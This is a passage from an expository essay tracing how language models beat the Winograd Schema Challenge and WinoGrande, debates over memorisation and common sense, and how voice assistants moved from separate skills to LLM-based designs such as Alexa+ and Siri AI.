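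Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that most of the other five teams had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples. On new examples, these programs did no better than chance. A later program's reasoning procedure solved 84.2% of the standard schemas when people analysed the sentences and supplied the background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software analysed the sentences. The programmers had automated the reasoning but not the supply of background facts, many of which are rarely needed.

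Language models learned from text instead. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and let neural networks judge which version was more probable. Other researchers then turned to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The table gives the main results on the standard collection of 273 sentences and on WinoGrande, a larger collection from 2019:

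| Year | System | Test | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | Standard 273 | 57.1% | 92.1–96.5% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | Standard 273 | 63.7% | 92.1–96.5% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, not fine-tuned | Standard 273 | 70.7% | 92.1–96.5% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned | Standard 273 | 72.5% | 92.1–96.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | Standard 273 | 90.1% | 92.1–96.5% |
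| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | WinoGrande | 79.1% | 94.0% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | Standard 273 | 88.3% | 92.1–96.5% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, fine-tuned on several tests | WinoGrande | 91.3% | 94.0% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, shown a few examples | WinoGrande | 87.5% | 94.0% |

The jump in 2019 came from more general training and, to a lesser extent, from fine-tuning on more schemas. RoBERTa was an improved version of BERT that had trained for longer on more text. After fine-tuning on the same set of student-written schemas, BERT scored about 72% and RoBERTa 83.1%. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on WinoGrande's much larger set instead added another seven points.

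### Building WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that the models were exploiting patterns that the people who wrote the schemas had left by accident. Other researchers had already found that word association could solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. Sakaguchi and colleagues set out to build a collection that was both larger and harder:

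1. Paid online workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which kept the topics varied.
2. Three other workers checked each question. It survived if most of them chose the right answer, if they found it unambiguous, and if the words around the pronoun did not give the answer away. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed.
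3. A filtering program called AfLite removed questions with patterns that people would not easily notice.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those questions, and used the model to turn each remaining one into a list of numbers. Their filter, AfLite, trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and had them predict the answers to questions outside their samples. A question became a candidate for removal if the predictions for it were right at least 75% of the time. AfLite removed the 500 most predictable questions and repeated the process with new classifiers until it found fewer than 500 candidates. This left 12,282 questions.

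AfLite removed a question about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can solve this by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved. It can solve the paired question, which uses "dull" instead, by matching that negative word with the thing he ignored. AfLite kept a question in which Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school". The filter can't distinguish a shortcut from understanding, because it removes whatever is easy to predict from RoBERTa's numbers. This could include questions that RoBERTa handled for good reasons.

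The filter did make the test harder. RoBERTa reached 79.1% only after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which AfLite had rejected. When it trained on just the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance, but it scored 74.7% after training on a similar number of mostly unfiltered ones. RoBERTa had evidently learned something from the rejected questions that also worked on the filtered test. It may have been common sense, or it may have been another pattern that AfLite did not detect.

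Making WinoGrande so large lowered its quality. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered questions no longer had the paired question that protected against simple tricks. In one question, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because either the tables or the tablecloths "were square", but the sentence has already described the tablecloths as square.

The human score of 94% is based on the majority vote of three workers. If each worker were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. UNICORN's 91.3% may therefore be better than a typical person's score.

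### Whether the models had common sense

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped write the 2012 proposal, later assessed the challenge's outcome with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Gary Marcus. Kocijan had built the BERT system in the table. The five accepted that machines had largely overcome the challenge but denied that this showed common sense. They thought the mistake had been to assume that machines must resolve pronouns the way people do.

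Part of their case rests on work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who had blamed the high scores on lenient marking, leftover patterns and leaks from the training text, and found that performance dropped significantly when they corrected for these. One stricter method gives credit only when a program gets both sentences of a pair right, so a program that ignores the special word scores zero instead of 50%.

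Kocijan and colleagues add that a fine-tuned model may be able to use the fact that small things fit into large ones only to choose between two nouns. Models that chose the right answer often couldn't pick the right explanation for it, and language models still gave nonsensical answers to other everyday questions.

Simple word association can't explain much of the result. RoBERTa got 246 of the 273 standard sentences right. Even if these included all 37 that association can solve, it still got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. The fine-tuning argument doesn't apply to GPT-3, which scored 88.3% without fine-tuning, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis did not cover such models. The evidence about explanations and nonsensical answers is more persuasive, but it comes from models that are now several years old.

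An obvious reply is that the authors changed the standard after machines had met it. In 2012 Levesque and colleagues wrote that if statistical methods over large collections of text worked better than their own approach, "so be it". They also said that the test concerned behaviour, and they left aside whether a program that passed was really thinking. By that standard, a program that reaches the human score has passed, whatever method it used.

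This reply is partly fair, but the 2012 paper also said that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, would go against the spirit of the test. And some researchers had objected long before any program did well. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would inspire clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence without any progress on understanding. Eduard Hovy, a language researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

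The conclusion drawn from a pass changed more than the pass mark did. Withdrawing that conclusion was reasonable if programs that passed then failed at other tasks that require common sense. The fact that the programs turned out to be language models would not have been enough reason, since the proposal had explicitly allowed for that.

### Memorised schemas and reworded ones

The proposal called for testing on hidden schemas, but most published scores are for sentences that have been on the web since about 2011, so the models may have seen the answers in training. RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data for Meta's Llama 1 models, contains 58.2% of the standard schemas.

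*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of exam-style questions, points out that finding an answer online doesn't prove that a model has memorised it. The study tests for memorisation by changing a question's wording while keeping the knowledge it requires. If the model relied on familiar wording, its accuracy should fall. But accuracy could also fall if the model had never seen the question and simply reasoned better about the original wording. To separate these explanations, researchers need to reword some questions that the model has probably seen and some that it hasn't.

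Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, did this with 18 open models. They took 100 standard schemas and 100 questions from the WinoGrande test set, whose official answers are private, and reworded all of them so that the missing noun came at the end. The scores are percentages, and the last row is the average for all 18 models:

| Model | Standard, original | Standard, reworded | WinoGrande, original | WinoGrande, reworded |
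|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 91 | 68 | 79 | 69 |
| Llama 2 70B | 88 | 66 | 79 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86 | 58 | 73 | 64 |
| OPT 66B | 82 | 58 | 71 | 52 |
| Pythia 12B | 79 | 49 | 61 | 60 |
| Average | 82 | 58 | 68 | 59 |

With the original wording, the models scored 14 points higher on the standard schemas than on WinoGrande. This advantage disappeared after rewording, as one would expect if much of it came from the standard schemas being in the models' training data, though WinoGrande's filter also made its original questions harder.

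Memorisation can't explain the whole drop, because scores also fell on WinoGrande. Gevers and colleagues reworded the 1,267 questions in its validation set, leaving out some flawed ones. Pythia 12B's score fell from 63% to 52% after the rewording, although its training data contained none of the questions. The RedPajama dataset contained 22, mostly from academic papers quoting them as examples, and the Llama 1 models did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest.

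But these drops don't establish a failure to reason either, because the rewording also changed the scoring. For an original question, the researchers filled in each noun and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the words after it. For a reworded one, they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves, so a model might prefer "trophy" to "suitcase" just because it is the more common word. Gevers and colleagues think their method better measures understanding of the pronoun, but they accept that the change in scoring could explain the drops. Settling the question would require scoring both wordings the same way.

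The models are also old. The newest, Gemma 2, dates from 2024, and the best scored 78% on the original validation questions, well below GPT-4's 87.5%. It is an open question how far the scores of the leading 2026 models would fall.

### One small task as a stand-in

Levesque and colleagues hoped that a few dozen pronouns could test common sense in general. This might work for people, since someone who can solve the trophy schema can use the same knowledge to pack a suitcase. For a machine, the link between the two abilities has to be shown separately. The fine-tuned RoBERTa could tell whether a pronoun referred to the trophy or the suitcase almost as accurately as a person, but it couldn't hold a conversation about either. The task as published therefore did not require general intelligence, which clearly contradicts the sufficiency claim for this task.

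Winograd schemas leave out pronouns with no noun to refer back to, such as "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home". A system that can solve the hard cases also does not necessarily manage the easy ones. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that language models that did well on Winograd schemas were less accurate on certain pronouns in ordinary text than systems trained specifically to resolve them.

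When a task is small and has a clear score, researchers also tend to train models specifically to raise that score. Levesque and colleagues supplied no training examples because they wanted to test programs that already understood language. Within a decade, other researchers had produced tens of thousands of them. If the schemas are new to both models, a high score from a model that wasn't trained for the test is therefore better evidence of general ability than the same score from one that was fine-tuned for it.

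Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any collection of short questions of a single type can test common sense adequately. They suggest having programs answer open questions about a long document, or carry out an unfamiliar task from spoken or written instructions. Such tests cover more of what people mean by understanding, but someone has to judge the answers, a problem Levesque had tried to avoid.

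## Voice assistants built from separate skills, 2011 to 2022

Voice assistants are meant to carry out spoken instructions, one of the tasks that Kocijan and colleagues suggested as a better test of common sense. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. For about a decade, their makers extended them mainly by adding one skill at a time, such as setting alarms or ordering taxis, and the assistants could do little outside those skills. Each skill was a restricted version of the full task of understanding and carrying out whatever a user might say.

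### From a spoken request to a reply

Designers sorted requests by intent, meaning what the user wants, such as a new calendar entry. Each intent had slots for the details, such as a name or a time. An article in Communications of the ACM, from the year after Siri reached the iPhone, gives the example "Schedule dinner with Lisa at 6 tonight". A typical assistant handled such a request in five steps:

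1. Speech recognition software turned the sound into text.
2. A classifier compared the text with the intents it covered and chose the most probable one, in this case a new calendar entry.
3. Another program filled the slots. It labelled "dinner" as the event, "Lisa" as the guest and "6 tonight" as the time, then looked for a Lisa in the address book and converted the time into a date and an hour.
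4. The assistant sent these values to the calendar. For other intents it called an outside service, such as OpenTable for restaurants.
5. It put the values into a ready-made sentence, such as "Dinner with Lisa is in your calendar for 6 p.m.", and a speech synthesiser read the sentence aloud.

Slots are hard to fill because ordinary words are ambiguous. In a public conversation in May 2025, printed as Freethink's *Siri co-founder*, Adam Cheyer gave the example "Book a four-star restaurant in Boston". He said that Book and Star are both names of American towns and that the country has 13 Bostons. People never consider these readings, but a program that stores millions of place and business names has to rule them out. Raymond Perrault of SRI International, the research institute where Siri began, gave a similar example, "Get me two tickets to *The Artist*", which makes sense only to a listener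 who knows that *The Artist* is a film. His team dealt with such cases by compiling very long lists of films, people, addresses and organisations, and sorting them into categories.

Developers also had to foresee different wordings. Dan Faulkner of Nuance, a speech-recognition company, told the same magazine that even a yes-or-no question needed an extensive list of possible answers. Callers might say "yup", "that's correct" or, in the American South, "yes, ma'am".

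### Requests that fell between skills

Suppose the same user says, "Book a table near my dentist for half an hour after my appointment." The classifier has to choose one intent, and the best match is a restaurant booking. The restaurant skill has a slot for the time, but filling it requires looking up the appointment in the calendar, which belongs to another skill. The assistant might ask what time the user wants, or search for a restaurant called "My Dentist". An engineer could connect the restaurant skill to the calendar, but the taxi and cinema skills would need the same connection.

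Follow-up remarks cause a different problem. Suppose a user schedules dinner with Lisa and then says, "Actually, make it seven and let her know." By itself, "make it seven" could refer to a thermostat, an alarm or the music volume, and nothing in the sentence shows who "her" is. Engineers wrote software that carried details over from one request to the next. But *Neural model robustness for skill routing in large-scale conversational AI systems* (2021), which describes how large commercial assistants chose between skills, lists multi-turn conversations and context carryover as special scenarios. Outside these scenarios, some systems chose a skill largely by how the classifier labelled the request.

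An assistant can fairly easily carry details from one request to the next within a single skill. After "What's the weather in Paris?", "And tomorrow?" needs only a new date in the same intent. Between skills, someone has to specify that the guest in a calendar entry can become the recipient of a message, which is especially awkward when different companies wrote the two skills. In January 2019, Cheyer complained that users could ask an assistant whether a play had tickets left but had to switch to a different app to buy them (SiliconANGLE, *Signs of progress for AI, but when will it become truly essential?*, 2019).

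### Why each new skill helped less

An assistant with 100 intents has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs that a user might combine in one request. With 200 intents it has 19,900, so doubling the intents roughly quadruples the pairs. Each new intent can be paired with every existing one, so the hundredth adds 99 pairs and the thousandth adds 999.

These figures overstate the work, because nobody wants most of the pairs and one rule can cover many of them. For example, a program can split "Turn off the lights and play some jazz" at the word "and" and treat the halves as separate requests. The rule fails when one half depends on the other, as in "Find out when the last train leaves and set an alarm for an hour before". The program also has to keep "Play something by Simon and Garfunkel" whole, so splitting requests correctly takes some knowledge of the world.

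Even requests that needed only one skill became harder to handle as skills multiplied. *Just ASK* (2017) explains that other teams at Amazon wanted voice features much faster than Alexa's language experts could add them. Amazon therefore built tools that let developers, first inside the company and then outside it, create skills without those experts. By November 2017 developers had used them to build more than 25,000 skills. *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention* (2018) reports that more than 100 new skills appeared every week, whereas makers of traditional assistants had launched two to four new built-in subject areas a year.

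Many voice assistant skills overlapped. Alexa had more than 50 that could answer requests for recipes. *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting* (2018) describes an experiment in which a neural network had to choose the right skill out of 1,500 or decide that none fitted. For instance, it was meant to send "What does a peacock say" to a skill called Zookeeper. The network was right 80.65% of the time. A live assistant could do better by using context, which the experiment left out, and some mistakes may have been harmless, since a cook who wants lasagne may not care which recipe skill replies. Even so, a wrong choice for nearly one request in five would be a lot for a product that people use every day.

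A new skill can therefore make an assistant worse. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day. A recipe skill correctly handles 2,000 of them and wrongly captures 100 that belong to other skills, for a net gain of 1,900. Years later, when skills already cover the common requests, somebody adds one that identifies cheeses. It correctly handles 60 requests a day, but if it also captures 100 that belong to other skills, the result is a net loss of 40. The benefit of a skill depends on how often people need it, which falls as a team works down the list, under the long-tail calculation given earlier, but the risk of confusion doesn't necessarily fall too.

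*A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes one way engineers reduced the confusion in Alexa. One network cuts the list of 1,500 subject areas to a few candidates, and a second uses context to compare them. This makes the choice more accurate, but the system still looks for the single best match, so it doesn't help with the table near the dentist.

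Users also had no good way to find out what skills existed, and a skill they didn't know about was no use to them, however well it worked. A phone can display a page of icons, but an assistant that can only speak can't read out thousands of names.

### What improved and what did not

Speech recognition improved steadily. Engineers measure its accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2012 Peter Mahoney of Nuance said that the company's dictation software got well above 90% of a new user's words right at the first attempt, compared with 75% to 80% in earlier versions. By 2017 a Microsoft system had an error rate of 5.1% on a standard set of recorded telephone calls, about the same as professional transcribers.

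These gains matter more than they may seem to, because one wrong word can spoil a request. If errors are independent, an assistant that gets 95% of words right instead of 80% will transcribe the whole request about Lisa correctly 70% of the time instead of 21%. Noise was still a problem in 2012, when Roger Moore, the editor of the journal *Computer Speech and Language*, pointed out that Siri was no use in a pub or a train station.

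Correct transcription did not guarantee a sensible reply. Cathy Pearl, who worked on conversation design at Google, asked an assistant what time her local library opened the next day and got a list of the top-rated libraries in her area. Quartz's *A Siri creator is still surprised by how much Siri can’t do*, written seven years after Siri's launch, quoted one of the assistant's creators, Norman Winarsky, as saying that it had fallen short of his predictions in several key ways. The article also noted that Siri still had trouble using information it should have had about its user.

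Users adapted to what the assistants could do. Bill Stasior, who had led Siri at Apple from 2012, said in a 2019 interview that everyone learned which commands worked and which didn't. iDrop News' *Former Siri Boss Says Virtual Assistants Still Have a Long Way* quotes him as saying that the situation was "improving very rapidly", though there was still a long way to go. This adaptation makes it harder to measure progress from users' requests, because an assistant's success rate will rise if users stop asking for things that fail, even if nobody improves the software.

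### The dispute in 2019

Stasior blamed the way engineers had built the assistants. iPhone in Canada's *Former Siri Chief Says Today’s Virtual Assistants Still Have a Long Way* (2019) quotes him as saying that most machines are designed for specific tasks and "don't have a general understanding of the world the way humans do". Users, however, may ask an assistant to do almost any task or answer almost any question. His explanation resembles the necessity claim, but he did not say that such understanding was out of reach, and he expected long-term machine learning research to help.

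Boris Katz, a researcher at MIT, was more pessimistic. In the 1980s he had developed START, a program that answered questions in ordinary English, and IBM later used some of its ideas in Watson. In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they’re doomed*, Knight (2019) interviewed him about the virtual assistants that followed. Katz was proud of having contributed to them and almost embarrassed by how "incredibly stupid" they were. He said that machine learning is very good at finding regularities, and that language is full of them because people keep saying the same things. A system that captures these regularities can seem intelligent, but he didn't think the technology would ever produce real understanding.

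This is a convincing account of the assistants of the time, which did well on common requests in common wordings and badly on unusual ones. But Katz also made a prediction about machine learning, and his reasons for it were weaker. One was that children learn language by seeing and touching things while they hear people talk about them, not from an encyclopedia, so he wanted AI research to draw on developmental psychology and neuroscience. That is a good reason to think that people learn differently from machines, but it doesn't show that a machine trained on text can't acquire the same abilities.

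Katz also said that machines could not, for example, work out what "it" refers to in "This book would not fit in the red box because it is too small", which is nearly the same as the trophy and suitcase schema. Eight months after the interview, RoBERTa came close to the human score on such sentences, using the kind of machine learning he had criticised. Katz could reply, as Kocijan and colleagues did, that a correct answer isn't understanding, but his prediction would then need another test, and he didn't propose one.

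Cheyer called the original version of Siri a "do engine" because users could order a taxi, reserve a table or buy tickets to a basketball game by voice. He had thought that computers could be made to understand the words at a large scale. The hard part was common sense, such as knowing what a restaurant is and what steps a reservation involves. Researchers had spent decades trying to enter such knowledge by hand, and he had no idea how a system would ever acquire as much of it as people have. When he tried LLMs, he was astonished that they had picked up much of it as a side effect of learning to predict the next word. This is one expert's impression and not a measurement, but Cheyer was well placed to judge how hard the problem had been.

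Apple may not have tried very hard with Siri, which weakens Siri's record as evidence against building an assistant by adding separate skills. Marc Weber, a curator at the Computer History Museum, writes that only a portion of Siri's abilities were fully deployed. iDrop News blamed Siri's problems on several years of neglect and reorganisation at Apple. Alexa is a better test because Amazon opened it to thousands of outside developers. It still had overlapping skills and requests that no skill could handle.

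### The Alexa Prize

Amazon also paid for research on conversation without a fixed task. In 2016 it announced the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built "socialbots", programs that chat with Alexa users about subjects such as films, sport and politics. Ram, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, explain that Amazon chose not to use the Turing test because users knew they were talking to a machine and the aim was a conversation they would want to continue.

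To win a $1 million grant for its university, a team had to average at least 4.0 out of 5 with a panel of judges and keep at least two-thirds of its conversations in the final coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. Ram and colleagues expected this to take several years. They thought large amounts of data and feedback from real users would speed up the research. Users talked to the socialbots for more than 40,000 hours in the first year.

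No team ever met the target. The results of the finals come from Amazon Science for 2017, Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California Davis*, Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020) and, for 2021, Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize*:

| Year | Winner | Average rating | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board, University of Washington | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s |
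| 2018 | Gunrock, University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s |
| 2020 | Emora, Emory University | 3.81 | – |
| 2021 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s |

Emora came closest to the required rating, but conversations in the 2020 final were short. VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its SocialBot challenge to boost conversational AI* reports that the average conversation across socialbots in the 2021 final lasted 12 minutes 42 seconds. This was more than double the 2020 average, which must therefore have been under six and a half minutes. Emora's successors held people's attention for longer but earned lower ratings. Each final had only a small group of judges, so part of the variation may be chance.

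Prem Natarajan, who ran language understanding for Alexa, thought the longer conversations showed great improvement in coherence and fluency. He expected further progress because Transformer-based networks were clearly helping and researchers had not yet used their full potential. Jakub Konrád, who led the Alquist team, thought that free-flowing conversation on any subject was getting close. His socialbot combined hand-written scenarios with a neural network that composed replies to unexpected remarks. When a user said that her children had disliked a film, for example, it could reply that this was strange, because it had thought the film was for children. Alquist sometimes chatted with users about their partners and its own, which nobody had programmed it to do. Both men were relying on new methods as well as additional parts, so their optimism was about steady measured progress.

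*Alexa Prize Grand Challenge 4 Awarded to Team from Czech Technical University* (2021) gives a less flattering explanation for the longer conversations. Its author, who had talked to many of the socialbots each year, found that they had become better at asking questions and interpreting the answers. But a conversation often felt like an interrogation, and a user who asked a question in return often got another question instead of an answer. A socialbot can prolong a conversation this way without becoming much better at conversing. Konrád said the main difficulty was getting to know a stranger, which his team approached with questions such as "Did you have a fun weekend?"

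The ratings from ordinary users rose at first. The average in the semifinals went from about 2.9 in 2017 to 3.2 in 2018, and Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, put it at 3.47 in 2020. After that, the best socialbots did worse on both of Amazon's main measures. The figures below show the highest average rating over seven days around the time of each final, and the length that one conversation in ten exceeded:

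| Contest | Highest user rating | Longest tenth of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.71 | over 14 min 19 s |
| 2021 | 3.56 | over 12 min 7 s |
| 2023 | 3.50 | over 9 min 8 s |

Individual parts of the socialbots improved during the same period. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used newly labelled conversations to retrain the software that Amazon gave the teams. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 79% at identifying the topic of a remark, and from 64% to 75% at identifying the intent. These gains did not show up in the ratings, but the better parts may well have helped, since the users and their expectations also changed.

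The number of possible paths through a hand-written conversation grows quickly with its length. If a user can take each exchange in five directions, six exchanges give 5^6 = 15,625 paths. *Project Goldfinch* reports that the Stanford team produced over 2,000 pieces of branching dialogue and found that their number became "completely unmanageable" beyond a certain depth. The team switched off the follow-ups that users rarely reached. Conversations that included the more general pieces had an average rating of 3.59, compared with 3.24 for the rest, but users who were already enjoying themselves may have talked for long enough to reach those pieces.

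Amazon's researchers doubted that better parts would be enough. Gabriel and colleagues wrote that complete solutions to the problems of conversation "will likely require a system at parity with human intelligence", and Hu and colleagues repeated the sentence a year later. This is close to the necessity claim, but the two papers cited in its support don't establish it. One describes a Microsoft system that could only translate news, and the other reports human parity for a system that could only transcribe telephone calls.

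By the fifth contest, in 2023, the teams had LLMs. Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) report in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* that some socialbots were competitive without any hand-written content for the first time. In earlier years, the leading teams had all needed large amounts of it. But ratings were lower than in 2021, which Johnston and colleagues attribute to users expecting more after trying text chatbots. The larger models also took longer to reply, and socialbots still often changed the subject before the user was ready. A team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, won, but Amazon Science confirmed that once again no team had met the 20-minute target.

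## Voice assistants rebuilt on large language models

The LLM-based socialbots of 2023 only had to talk. Over the next three years, Amazon, Google and Apple used LLMs to rebuild their voice assistants, which also had to carry out tasks such as setting alarms and booking tables. The new method handled most of the requests that no single skill had covered. But the assistants didn't improve immediately, and at first some simple commands became slower or less reliable.

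### How one model handles a whole request

In the older design, a classifier picked one intent and the matching skill filled in its slots. In the new one, an LLM receives the conversation so far, the latest request, and a list of tools with short descriptions. A tool is software that the model can call, such as a calendar search. The model writes the call in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then calls another tool or replies to the user.

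"Book a table near my dentist for half an hour after my appointment" was too much for the older design because it needed both the calendar and the restaurant skill. An LLM-based assistant could handle it in six steps:

1. It searches the calendar and finds a dental appointment on Thursday from 3 to 3.45 p.m., with the clinic's address.
2. It works out that the table should be for 4.15.
3. It searches for restaurants near that address with a free table at that time.
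4. It finds two and asks the user which one to book.
5. The user says, "The second one, for two people", and it books that restaurant.
6. It tells the user what it has booked.

Nobody had to write a rule connecting restaurants with dentists. The follow-up "Actually, make it seven and let her know" works for the same reason. The text that the model receives still includes the dinner with Lisa, so the model can link "it" to the dinner and "her" to Lisa.

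Engineers still have to add a tool for every service. Engadget's *If you don't like using Siri* notes that Apple's new assistant works with other companies' apps only if their developers support it. But adding a tool to a hundred existing ones now takes only one description, whereas a new skill in the older design might have needed connections to all hundred existing skills.

### Alexa+, Siri and Gemini for Home

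Amazon first demonstrated an LLM-based Alexa in September 2023 but did not announce the finished product, Alexa+, until February 2025. According to Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026), just over a million people had access by June 2025, and tens of millions could opt in by January 2026. Amazon opened Alexa+ to all Prime members in the United States in February 2026 and charged everyone else $19.99 a month. MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026) reports that Alexa+ uses LLMs from Amazon's own Nova family and from Anthropic.

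A month later, Amazon director Moz Thomas told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* that tens of millions of members were using Alexa+ and that customers were talking to Alexa twice as much as before. That may be a good sign, though people also talk more to an assistant that misunderstands them. Amazon's claim that customers complete three times as many purchases is better evidence that it works, at least for shopping. Amazon's figure of 400 million customers in a year is for a different product, the shopping-site assistant that it called Rufus until May 2026 (Modern Retail, *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping*, 2026).

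Alexa+ was still spreading to new countries in late 2026, reaching Japan on 29 October as a free early-access version. ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) gives the price after early access as 3,000 yen a month, with no extra charge for Prime members.

Apple took longer. In June 2024 it showed a version of Siri that could answer questions from the user's own messages and emails, and in March 2025 it postponed the release. According to Bloomberg, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told staff in August 2025 that engineers had tried to join two systems, one for familiar commands such as timers and one based on LLMs for everything else. The combination wasn't good enough, so they rebuilt Siri on a single new design. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models.

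The new assistant, Siri AI, came out with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). At first it worked only in English, and the only phones it ran on were the iPhone 15 Pro and later models. By then Apple had agreed to pay $250 million to settle a customer lawsuit over the delay. In November MacRumors reported that Apple was testing a free daily allowance for Siri AI, with an option for people who reach the limit.

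Google announced Gemini for Home in August 2025 as a replacement for Google Assistant on its speakers and displays, and began giving American users early access that October.

Reviewers found that the new Siri followed conversations much better than the old one. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?* tested a beta version by asking it to turn on a 7:30 alarm and then asking which other alarms were set for around that time. Siri mentioned 7:33 and 7:36, and turned both on when asked for "those" as well. SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta* (2026) reports many misfires in an early beta but more successes, and considers the result about equal to Apple's demonstration two years earlier. In one test, Siri identified the reviewer's Japanese homework from a conversation with a tutor.

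### Why better understanding was not enough

Some failures had little to do with language. When the Techlicious reviewer asked when a contact had last called, Siri replied that it had no record of any call, although there had been several. It had apparently understood the question but couldn't access the call history. SlashGear's reviewer had to wait more than a week for an iPad to index the personal data that Siri uses.

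A long request also gives an assistant more chances to go wrong. If each of the six steps in the restaurant booking works 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole booking succeeds

0.95^6 ≈ 74%

of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 94% of the time. To complete 99% of bookings, the assistant would have to get each step right 99.83% of the time, which is about one error in 600 steps.

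The older assistants also used a chain of steps, but they usually stopped early on a request like this. An LLM-based assistant attempts it and may fail at the fifth step, after the user has come to expect a table. But it can sometimes detect a mistake and try again. If it caught and corrected half its errors, the success rate per step would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and the rate for the whole booking from 74% to 86%.

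Real errors aren't independent, and a test by researchers at Tencent suggests that this can lower success rates further. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave five commercial voice agents everyday requests and a set of 80 tools. When a request needed one tool, the agents chose the right one with the right details at the first attempt in 97% to 100% of cases. When users made five or six requests together, the agents got every call right in only 64% to 89% of cases. Grok Voice 3.0, for example, scored 97% with one tool. Five independent calls at that rate would all succeed 84% of the time, but the agent scored 76%. The samples are small, but all five agents did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so handling several requests at once seems to make each one harder.

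### When simple commands got worse

In July 2025 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported that Alexa+ had ignored him when he asked it to cancel an alarm, something the old Alexa had done for him hundreds of times. Daniel Rausch, the vice-president in charge of Alexa, told him that LLMs work with probabilities instead of strict rules, which had made Alexa more creative but less reliable. The LLMs were also slow. In an early demonstration inside Amazon, the new assistant took more than 30 seconds to play a song. In response, Amazon combined more than 70 models and sent each request to a suitable one, so a simple command didn't have to wait for the largest model.

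Amazon therefore went back to sorting requests before handling them, as the older assistants had, but it now had a general model for requests that fit no category. Apple's attempt to combine an old system with a new one had failed, so this kind of arrangement is evidently hard to get right.

Siri AI had similar trouble after its release. РБК-Україна's *Масштабний збій Siri в iOS 27*, which relays a report by Macworld, describes delays with basic commands on the Apple Watch, even on recent models, and lost connections to Apple's servers that erased the conversation so far. BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* reports that Siri sometimes gave no response to a question. Siri also said that a film wasn't playing at all, while Gemini found it at a cinema ten minutes' drive away.

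The older assistants weren't perfectly reliable either. In the same month as Roose's article, before Google replaced its Assistant on home devices, Google's Anish Kattukaran publicly apologised for how unreliable it had become on them. But even a small decline on simple commands is easy to notice. Suppose a household gives 20 simple commands a day. An old assistant that gets 99.5% of them right fails once in ten days, while a new one that gets 97% right fails six times. The new one may be far better at complicated requests, but people had learned not to make those, as Stasior observed in 2019, and a household that only wants lights and timers would be worse off with the upgrade.

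### Tests with simulated callers

Reviews like these depend on what each reviewer happened to ask. Controlled tests give every system the same tasks, but most test models that companies sell to developers, not Alexa+ or Siri AI.

The best-known family of tests began with τ-bench, released in 2024 by Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. One LLM plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange a jigsaw puzzle. The system under test gets a set of tools and the shop's written policy. At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the correct result, so the system fails if the exchange didn't go through, even if the conversation was pleasant.

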